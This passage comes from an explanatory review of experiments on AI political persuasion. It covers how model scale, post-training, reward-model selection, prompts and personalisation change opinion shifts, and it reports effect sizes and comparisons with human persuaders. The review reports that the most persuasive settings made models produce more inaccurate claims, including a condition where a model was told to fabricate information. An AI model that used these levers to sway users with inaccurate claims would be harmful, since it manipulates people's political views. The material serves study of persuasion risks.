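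The largest open model had 72 billion parameters, so all the evidence above that size comes from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for these two models instead of 300 billion, the S-shaped curves fit better than the others by a wider margin, with AIC differences of roughly 15 to 25. Assuming a larger size flattens the curve because the same persuasive effect then corresponds to a greater increase in size.

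The experiment measured size by active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given piece of text. Some models use only part of their network at a time, so even if the reported total of 1.7 or 1.8 trillion parameters is right, the active number could be far lower. The assumed 300 billion could be too low or about right.

The two commercial models had also gone through their developers' post-training. If this made them less persuasive, the curve would flatten at the top even though size still helped. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that unlikely because it would be hard to suppress persuasion without harming related skills such as creative writing, and because both models complied with every request. The companies' training might instead have made the models more persuasive than the standard 10,000 examples would have. In that case, the effect of size would be even smaller than the curve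 suggests.

The journal version made more cautious claims than the preprint. Its title replaced "log scaling law" with "diminishing returns" and limited the claim to "single-message" persuasion. The preprint had reported that size helped "only to the extent" that it improved task completion. The journal version called task completion a "potential mediator", or possible link, between size and persuasiveness, and added that the study design did not allow strong conclusions about it. The preprint's imminent ceiling became an "effective ceiling" that models "may soon reach". However, the new curves supported a stronger claim, since the best-fitting one implied sharper diminishing returns than the log-linear slope.

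### How the two studies fit together

Anthropic's study encouraged talk of rapid improvement, but Bocconi University, where a co-author of the second study works, publicized that study with the message that an "AI persuasion apocalypse may not be imminent", at least from making models bigger. The two sets of results are compatible, because new generations of Claude could have become more persuasive mainly through better training, even if size alone added little. Both experiments tested Claude 3 Opus, and its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of the human writers in either one.

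Other work from 2024 also found that larger models were more persuasive, but did not treat size as decisive. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an automated benchmark built partly from natural experiments on social media. Larger models were generally more persuasive on it, but targeted training greatly improved small ones. Automated scores deserve less weight here than experiments with human readers, because when Anthropic had models judge persuasiveness, their scores did not correlate well with people's. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the relationship between persuasiveness and size as approximately logarithmic, and suggests that beyond some point training data and fine-tuning may matter more than size.

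In their 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word static message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which allows a rough comparison between the models. The reported differences between conversation and message imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 percentage points for both models, although GPT-4.5 took an estimated five to six times as much computation to pretrain. This is consistent with short messages being close to a ceiling. But the models were tested in separate studies on different sets of issues, and their post-training differed, so these differences could hide a real advantage for the larger model.

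The evidence for a ceiling also applies only to models not trained to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues put the maximum at about 12 percentage points, averaged across issues, and noted that it could be higher for models trained specifically for the task. They also thought larger models might have persuasive abilities that don't show in a 200-word text, and their later experiments found that size continued to help in conversation.

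## 2025: does scale matter more in conversation?

In a conversation, a persuader can find out what the other person objects to and try a second argument when the first one fails, which isn't possible in a single 200-word message. If larger models are better at this, they could be more persuasive in a chat even if they no longer write more persuasive short messages. The ceiling that the 2024 experiment suggested for static messages would then be a poor guide to AI persuasion in general.

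Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a July 2025 preprint that *Science* published in December.

### Three experiments with nineteen models

The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 42,357 British participants, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, participants wrote their view of a political issue, then chatted with a randomly chosen model, which argued for one of 707 positions. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

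The first experiment, the main test of scale, compared 13 models on ten positions taken from YouGov polls. As in 2024, the researchers chose positions with moderate public support. The second experiment tested training aimed at persuasion, and the third compared the newest commercial models. For the analysis of scale, the researchers excluded every model version they had trained to persuade. The remaining 17 models ranged from Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, with 500 million parameters, to xAI's Grok-3, which took an estimated 64,000 times as much computation to pretrain.

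The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of between 8.4 and 8.6 percentage points in each of the three experiments. This makes it reasonable to combine them, although they covered different issues. Up to 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, but the main results held when the researchers counted them as not having changed their minds.

### Conversation against a single message

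Some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 pp more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 pp and a conversation by 3.6 pp more. The paper reports these gains as 41 and 52 per cent, though the figures for GPT-4o imply 48 per cent. Conversation was initially about one and a half times as persuasive as a message, but for GPT-4o this advantage had almost disappeared a month later.

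A study published two months before the preprint had found no such advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. The model argued against each person's starting opinion in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
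- a single message tailored to the reader's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to lead people to persuade themselves.

Control groups read or chatted about board games. Most persuasive effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and neither kind of conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest of the four approaches and had no significant effect on views on immigration.

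The studies may disagree largely because they held different things constant. Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether interaction itself persuades people by making them think harder about an argument. They checked that the model made much the same arguments in every format by comparing one-sentence summaries of each text, written by GPT-4o. In the British experiments, a conversation contained about seven replies from the model, so people who chatted probably saw more arguments and evidence than people who read 200 words. The poor result for motivational interviewing fits this explanation, because the researchers had told the model not to introduce new arguments.

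The American conversations were also shorter, lasting from a few seconds to a few minutes. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that longer conversations might produce different results.

Their experiments may also have been too small to detect the gain. They calculated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp. If conversation makes a message about one and a half times as persuasive, it would raise an effect of 3 pp to 4.5 pp, a difference right at that limit. If it instead adds a fixed 3 pp, they should have detected it.

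The British experiments are better evidence that a longer chat persuades more than a short message, because they were larger and covered far more issues. But they do not show that the back-and-forth causes the difference. A fair test would compare a conversation with a written text of the same length that makes the same arguments.

### What ten times more computation adds

To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models the same training in ordinary, non-persuasive conversation. The table shows the models' results in the first experiment, with computation in units of 10²¹ floating-point operations.

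| Model | Pretraining computation | Persuasive effect (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 26 | 1.7 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 58 | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 168 | 5.4 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 336 | 4.9 | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 720 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
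| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 768 | 7.4 | 6.3 to 8.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 1,296 | 6.3 | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 6,300 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 36,450 | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |

Among these uniformly tuned models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 pp (95 per cent interval 1.42 to 2.25). The preregistered main analysis, which covered all 17 models, found a slope of 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13). Two of the experiments included both the smallest and largest Llama models, which differ about fiftyfold in computation. The larger model was more persuasive by 3.5 pp in the first and 2.2 pp in the second.

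These slopes assume a log-linear return. The researchers also fitted a curve that was free to bend and, as in 2024, tested both the line and the curve on models left out of the fitting. For all 17 models, the two predicted about equally well. For the uniformly tuned models, the curve predicted better, but only by 1.9 standard errors, so the researchers kept the line.

The gains in the table may flatten somewhat with scale. A straight line through the five models with the least computation rises about 2.7 pp per tenfold increase, compared with roughly 1.5 pp for the five with the most. With so few models, this difference could be chance. The steeper early slope may also reflect how weak the smallest models are, since Qwen1.5-0.5B had almost no persuasive effect. But the later slope is still well above zero, so the uniformly tuned models had not reached a ceiling at the scale of the largest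 Llama 3 model, which took about as much computation as GPT-4o is estimated to have taken.

### Two readings of the commercial results

For the other seven models, which their developers had post-trained, the slope was only 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The computation figures for the OpenAI and xAI models in this table are estimates from outside those companies.

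| Model | Pretraining computation (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1,296 | 8.7 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | 1,980 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,578 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 38,100 | 8.4 to 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 38,100 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 210,000 | 10.5 and 11.4 |
| Grok-3 | 464,000 | 9.1 |

One interpretation is that returns to scale level off near the frontier. Grok-3 took an estimated 180 times as much computation as GPT-3.5 but was only about half a point more persuasive. The slope for the developer-tuned models was also significantly lower than for the uniformly tuned ones. The uniformly tuned models only go up to about the scale of GPT-4o, so their results don't rule out a plateau above it.

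The other interpretation is that differences in post-training hide the effect of scale. Qwen1.5-72B appears in both tables because the researchers tested it with their own post-training and with Alibaba's. With the same pretraining, Alibaba's version was 2.4 pp more persuasive and matched a Llama model trained with 28 times as much computation. The two versions of GPT-4o differ by even more. If post-training can shift a model's effect by 2 or 3 pp, seven models are too few to reveal a slope of 1 or 2 pp. Errors in the computation estimates would also tend to flatten the line. The estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, is based on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4.

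The second interpretation is more convincing, because the Qwen and GPT-4o comparisons show directly that post-training makes a large difference. The interval for the developer-tuned models is also so wide that it includes both no effect of scale and the 1.83 pp found for the uniformly tuned ones. There is some evidence against a plateau, since GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than the August version of GPT-4o by 1.9 pp in one experiment and 3.0 pp in another, while the overall line predicts a gain of only 1.2 pp for that increase in computation. But GPT-4.5 may also have had better post-training, so this does not show that scale still helps at the frontier. To find out, a developer would need to apply the same full post-training to models of very different sizes, including some larger than GPT-4o.

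Hackenburg and colleagues extrapolated the overall trend line beyond the models they had tested. They took 10.6 pp as a frontier model's persuasive effect at the time, and predicted that ten times more computation would add 1.59 pp and a hundred times more would add 3.19 pp. That would bring the effect to about 12.2 and 13.8 pp. With the slope for the developer-tuned models, the gains would be only 0.3 and 0.6 pp. The researchers noted that even the gain they predicted from a hundredfold increase is smaller than the 3.5 pp difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, and that it is unclear how long investment in computing can sustain such growth.

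### Did conversation make scale more important?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale may increase persuasiveness more in conversation than in static messages. Comparing their slopes from 2024 and 2025 gives little support for this, but the comparison is rough because the 2024 study measured scale by parameters and the 2025 study measured it by computation.

The following conversion appears in neither paper. If developers increase parameters and training text at the same rate, each must grow by √10, or about 3.2 times, for computation to grow tenfold. The 2024 slope was 1.26 pp per natural-log unit of parameters, so the predicted gain is:

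1.26 × ln(3.16) ≈ 1.45 pp

If the amount of text stays fixed, ten times as much computation means ten times as many parameters, and the same slope gives 2.9 pp. This assumption is closer to how Alibaba built the Qwen1.5 family, which appears in both studies. Its 72-billion-parameter model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen1.5 model in the 2025 experiments and took 180 times as much computation to train.

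| Format and models | Gain per tenfold computation (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Static message, text grows with parameters | 1.45 | 0.75 to 2.15 |
| Static message, text stays fixed | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Conversation, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Conversation, uniformly tuned models | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |

Under the first assumption the slopes are nearly the same, and under the second scale mattered more for static messages. The studies also differed in country, issues and models, so a small difference in either direction could have other causes. A direct test would use models of widely varying sizes and randomly assign people to read a message from one or chat with one. The 2025 experiments did this only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Conversation increased the larger model's persuasive effect by 0.7 pp more than the smaller model's, but the margin of error on that difference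 is about 1.8 pp.

The two papers leave very different impressions even though their curves are similar. The 2024 paper emphasised diminishing returns and a possible ceiling, while the 2025 paper reports a "reliable persuasive return to model scale". They differ partly because the researchers chose between curves differently. In 2024 they gave weight to an S-shaped curve that fitted the data somewhat better than a straight line, whereas in 2025 they kept the straight line unless a bending curve was clearly better. In both cases the evidence for bending was suggestive but not decisive. Neither paper treats scale as the most promising way to make AI more persuasive, and the 2025 paper attributes larger gains to post-training and prompting.

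### When another model plays the listener

Experiments with tens of thousands of people are expensive, so some researchers use a second language model as the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based such a test on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a persuader chooses what information to reveal and a rational listener updates their beliefs in response. The persuader often does best by revealing only part of what they know.

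Cheng and You took claims from four collections of arguments and debates, including the one Anthropic released in 2024. A persuader model argued for each claim, and Llama-3.1-8B, playing the listener, chose a position on a seven-point scale. The persuader's score was how far the listener had moved towards the claim. More capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener considerably further. Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters, which persuaded about as well as much larger models. Its improvement carried over when other language models played the listener.

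As in the experiments on people, more capable models did better and training could make up for small size. But these results are much weaker evidence about human opinion. To check that the simulated listener was realistic, Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers judged its changes of position mostly reasonable in direction and size. The researchers did not measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' minds, and the transcripts came from a single pairing, DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.1-8B.

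A language model may also be swayed by things that don't sway people, such as length or a confident tone. A persuader trained against it could learn to exploit these weaknesses, and other language models may share them, so success against several simulated listeners does not guarantee success with people. Simulations help researchers find promising methods cheaply, but they cannot show how many more percentage points a larger model would shift human opinion, or where that shift would level off.

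### Why computation alone is now a poor guide

The 2025 slopes describe models released by the spring of that year. They can be used to predict the persuasiveness of later models only if pretraining computation still tracks ability in the same way. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok-3. On the overall 2025 line, such a model should be at least 1 pp less persuasive than a typical model of Grok-3's scale, even though the Claude model is more capable in general.

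*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that, as algorithms and data improve, the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If persuasiveness rose in step with general capability, a year of such progress would raise persuasiveness as much as a sixfold increase in computation, or about 1.2 pp on the 2025 line. AI could then become more persuasive every year even if computation stopped growing. But the estimate comes from standard AI benchmarks, and progress on those may not carry over to persuasion.

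Pretraining loss may be a better measure of scale for future experiments, because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as computation. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own a month later. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though loss leaves out the effects of post-training.

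## 2025: training, prompting and personalisation compared with size

Post-training produced one of the largest differences in the 2025 conversation experiments. Across all conditions of the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version (95 per cent interval 2.91 to 4.09). Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale.

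The overall scaling slope, 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in computation, makes it possible to compare this with size:

3.50 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold increases, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160

Achieving the same gain through scale alone would take about 160 times as much pretraining computation, assuming that the line continues that far. The slopes at the ends of the 95 per cent interval give anything from 44 to about 1,900 times. The 3.50 pp gain includes conversations in which a second model helped to choose the replies. Without that help, the two versions were 3.15 pp apart, which corresponds to about 96 times as much computation.

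The comparison does not show which kind of post-training made the difference.

### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion, both based on conversations from the first experiment.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their background. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion was furthest above the prediction, and trained Llama models on 9,270 of them.

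The other used a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers cut 56,283 conversations into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how far the person's opinion would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and how the person would rate the conversation, to help prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere.

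The reward model then selected replies during live conversations, without any change to the persuading model. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

The table gives the persuasive effects for two open models.

| Model | No persuasion training (pp) | Fine-tuning (pp) | Reward model (pp) | Both (pp) |
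|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points (1.89 to 2.75), about the same gain as the overall slope implies for 29 times as much computation. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

Fine-tuning may have failed because of how the researchers chose the examples. Some people change their minds more easily than others, whatever the AI writes, so many of the selected conversations probably succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade. A model that imitates them learns little about persuasion. The reward model was trained on unsuccessful conversations as well as successful ones, so it could learn which kinds of reply tend to persuade across thousands of people.

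With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 pp in the same experiment and took about 50 times as much computation to pretrain. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was still large. The experiment did not test whether a small reward model would work as well.

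Targeted training can make small models more persuasive than much larger ones. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* therefore argues that rules based on training computation, such as those in the EU AI Act and California's SB-1047 bill, miss part of a model's potential influence.

The reward model achieved much less with commercial models. It had no detectable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.80 pp in the third, for an average of 0.63 pp. One likely reason is that choosing among replies helps only if the replies differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the expected gain per reply is:

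gain ≈ 1.63 × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between true persuasiveness and the reward model's scores. The best of 12 random draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so extra candidates help only a little.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which would mean a smaller s. The reward model might also have ranked replies poorly when they came from models it had not seen in training, which would mean a smaller r. The results fit the first explanation better. Many of the reward model's training conversations came from the August version of GPT-4o, yet in the third experiment the reward model added only 0.3 pp to that version's effect, compared with 1.3 pp for GPT-4.5.

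A reward model could probably increase persuasiveness by more than these figures. All the candidate responses followed the same prompt, so the reward model could not choose between, say, a story and a set of statistics. The researchers also did not use it for reinforcement learning, which would have changed the persuading model itself.

### Eight prompts

Anyone who can use a chatbot can change its instructions, so prompting is the cheapest way to make one more persuasive. In all three experiments, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others described a strategy:

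- information: present many facts and pieces of evidence;
- debate: use rhetorical techniques from British parliamentary debates;
- norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones;
- storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative;
- moral reframing: connect the policy to the listener's own moral values;
- deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views at length before arguing.

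The last prompt described all six strategies and let the model use any of them or none.

| Prompt | Difference from basic, all experiments (pp) | Difference from basic, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
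| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The average persuasive effect was 10.60 pp with the information prompt, 27 per cent higher than the 8.34 pp with the basic one. Based on the overall slope of persuasion against computation, achieving the same gain through scale would take about 28 times as much computation, while changing the prompt takes almost no resources.

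Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Both come from research on how people persuade each other, and Hackenburg's team cautions that the result applies only to how language models carried them out. People may see an AI as less empathic than a human, for instance. Deep canvassing also spends turns on listening, which leaves fewer for making arguments in a conversation of ten turns at most. Motivational interviewing, which also relies on questions, did similarly badly in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

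The information prompt helped the strongest models most. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5's effect was 15.5 pp under the information prompt, compared with an average of 10.5 pp under the other seven prompts. For the August version of GPT-4o, the figures were 10.4 and 8.5 pp. GPT-4.5's lead was therefore 5.1 pp under the information prompt and 2.0 pp under the others.

The scaling slopes average over all eight prompts, including the weak ones. If better models gain more from good instructions, the slopes understate how much persuasiveness a better model adds for someone who knows how to prompt it. But GPT-4.5's strong response to the prompt may be due as much to its post-training as to its size.

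### Claim density

The most successful prompts also led models to make the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. In a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average counts of two professional fact-checkers.

Across prompts, each extra claim per conversation went with an extra 0.30 pp of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, claim density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 per cent among the models that developers had post-trained. These percentages describe differences between group averages, not differences between individual people.

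Claim density may also explain much of the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o. Under prompts other than the information prompt, the March version made 9.4 claims per conversation and the August version made 2.9. At 0.30 pp per claim, the 6.5 extra claims would account for about 1.9 pp of the 3.3 pp gap under those prompts.

The evidence that claims themselves persuade is weaker than these figures make it seem, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims. Prompting a model for facts also changes the tone of the conversation and how much the model writes. Participants' own answers give some independent support, since people who chatted under the more persuasive prompts also agreed more strongly, on average, that they had learned a lot.

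In the third experiment, persuasiveness depended on more than the number of claims. The norms prompt produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but was about 2 pp less persuasive, perhaps because a policy's popularity is a weaker reason to support it than evidence that it works. Under the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made fewer claims per conversation than Grok-3 (28 compared with 35) but moved opinion more (15.4 pp compared with 11.8 pp).

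Extra claims may also add less when a conversation already contains many. In the first two experiments, switching from the basic prompt to the information prompt raised the average to between eight and nine claims and added 0.2 to 0.4 pp per extra claim. In the third, it raised the average to 22 and added only 0.16 pp per extra claim. This is only suggestive because the models differed between experiments, but we would expect this pattern if people can take in only a limited amount of information.

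If information is what persuades, AI has an advantage over people because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. Hackenburg and his co-authors infer that it could surpass even elite human persuaders. A 2026 experiment took up this idea by examining throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, a lenient standard that 81 per cent of claims met. The table shows how accuracy and persuasion changed together.

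| Change | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | −12.5 | +3.5 |
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March) | −16.2 | +3.5 |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | −9.9 | +5.0 |
| Information prompt, Grok-3 | −28.4 | +2.8 |
| Reward model, open models | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Fine-tuning, open models | +4.9 | +0.3 |

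Every change that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. With the information prompt, more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate. The accuracy ratings for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 are less certain than those for GPT-4o, because the professional fact-checkers who validated the method saw only messages from the August version of GPT-4o.

To test whether false claims make these models more persuasive or are just a by-product of making so many claims, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 pp lower than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not significant. Across all conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive once they adjusted for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, conditions with more inaccurate claims were slightly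 less persuasive.

The fabrication test was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. By contrast, in Anthropic's 2024 study, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments. But those arguments were short texts, so readers could not challenge a dubious figure as they could in a conversation.

On balance, the by-product explanation fits the 2025 data better, and it also fits the results for size. Among the uniformly tuned models, the share of accurate claims rose from 40 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 74 per cent for the largest Llama model, and persuasiveness also rose. A future model that made 25 true claims per conversation might therefore persuade at least as well as one that made 25 claims of mixed accuracy.

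### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive someone could make an AI by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used one part of the data to predict which combinations would work best, then measured the effect in conversations not used for the prediction. Picking the combination with the highest score would have exaggerated the effect, because the top result in any large comparison owes its score partly to chance.

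In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, the average effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conditions. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

The combined gain is evidently smaller than the sum of the individual gains. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt already reached 15.5 pp, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personal data. Choosing the best setting for everything else raised this by less than half a point, well within the margin of error for 500 conversations. The reward model and the information prompt both tend to increase the number of claims, so using one may leave less for the other to add. The 15.9 pp is only the best result from the methods the researchers tried, on models available by spring 2025.

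### What personal data adds

Many people, like Altman in 2023, expect AI to be most persuasive when it knows whom it is talking to. Tailoring political messages to individuals is called microtargeting, and a language model could make it far cheaper by writing a different message for every voter.

The best-known evidence that personal data helps persuade people comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 820 people took part in short, multi-round online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, one side received basic demographic information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the people debating it had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without it, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller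 and not statistically significant.

Higher odds are easy to misread because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 per cent of people moved towards a human opponent, the odds would be 0.43. Odds 81.7 per cent higher would be 0.78, so about 44 per cent would move towards GPT-4. The 81.7 per cent figure also cannot be converted into percentage points on an opinion scale, because it reflects how many people moved and not how far.

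It also does not isolate the effect of personalisation. Both results compare GPT-4 with human debaters, and the fact that only one was significant does not establish that the two versions of GPT-4 differed from each other. With 820 people spread over four conditions, the difference between them is very uncertain.

Direct comparisons between tailored and generic messages have mostly found little difference in persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that inserted participants' demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt during the survey. The resulting messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than messages written without those details.

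Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for their tailored message over the generic one. They also gave GPT-4 the participants' background details in both kinds of conversation, so even combining personal data with a chance to reply made no clear difference.

However, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found in four studies that political advertisements tailored to people's personalities worked better than untailored ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage persisted despite a pop-up warning. Personality may predict what persuades someone better than age or party does, which would explain part of the disagreement between studies.

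The 2025 British experiments were large enough to detect a much smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations by giving the model the person's starting rating and written reasons, by fine-tuning models on personalised conversations, or by giving personal data to the reward model. The last two methods also used nine further details, such as age, ideology and trust in AI.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp without it, and no personalisation method added as much as 1 pp in any experiment. The average gain is slightly smaller than the scaling slope predicts from doubling computation. It is also compatible with the earlier null results, because those experiments could not measure a gain this small. The American experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 pp, and a debate experiment had only 820 participants.

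But even the unpersonalised models in these experiments could learn about each listener from their messages. The 0.43 pp is therefore the benefit of having some information in advance, and adapting to the listener at all may matter much more.

In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg suggested that the gain from personalisation may be small either because tailored text is not very effective or because GPT-4 is bad at tailoring it. These explanations lead to different forecasts. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose two messages each suit half the population, and either one moves opinion by 8 percentage points on average.

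| | Messages work almost equally well on everyone | Messages work very differently on different people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of the message that suits the listener (pp) | 9 | 12 |
| Effect of the other message (pp) | 7 | 4 |
| How often the AI picks the right one | 70% | 55% |
| Average effect with personalisation (pp) | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Average effect if the AI always picked the right one (pp) | 9 | 12 |

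In both cases personalisation adds 0.4 pp, close to the British result. Even perfect knowledge of every listener would add only 1 pp in the first case, but it would add 4 pp in the second, more than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg's team takes the small gain as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. That is plausible, because the information prompt worked well on average without tailoring. But an experiment that gives a model only a few facts about each person cannot rule out the second case. Hackenburg and Margetts likewise stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and that their null result might be a lower bound.

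None of these experiments gave a model a long history with the user. The models knew some of a stranger's survey answers and talked with them for minutes. An assistant that someone has used for a year may know their worries, their friends' opinions and which arguments have changed their mind before. Argyle and colleagues suggest that personalisation might still work with, among other things, information that is hard to obtain or repeated contact over time. A test would compare assistants that can use such a history with otherwise identical ones that cannot.

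## 2023 to 2026: from matching ordinary people to beating experts

The British experiments of 2025 compared AI models with one another, but not with human persuaders. Studies that did include people had mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues searched for such studies up to May 2025 and found seven that met their criteria. Together these had 17,422 participants and made 12 comparisons, on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

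To average results from different opinion scales, the meta-analysis converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled g was 0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a difference of 0.6 points.

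About 76 per cent of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The AI model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82 per cent of those differences, though none of the three was statistically significant by itself. With only 12 results, a formula combining these three factors could fit this closely by luck.

The human side varied too. In Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ordinary people wrote short messages to compete with those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Another of the seven studies compared a conversation with Claude to a campaign advertisement. A third was the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Its journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reports that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive side in 64.4 per cent of the debate pairs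 that were not tied. An average near zero across such different contests is weak evidence that AI and people were equally good at any one of them.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

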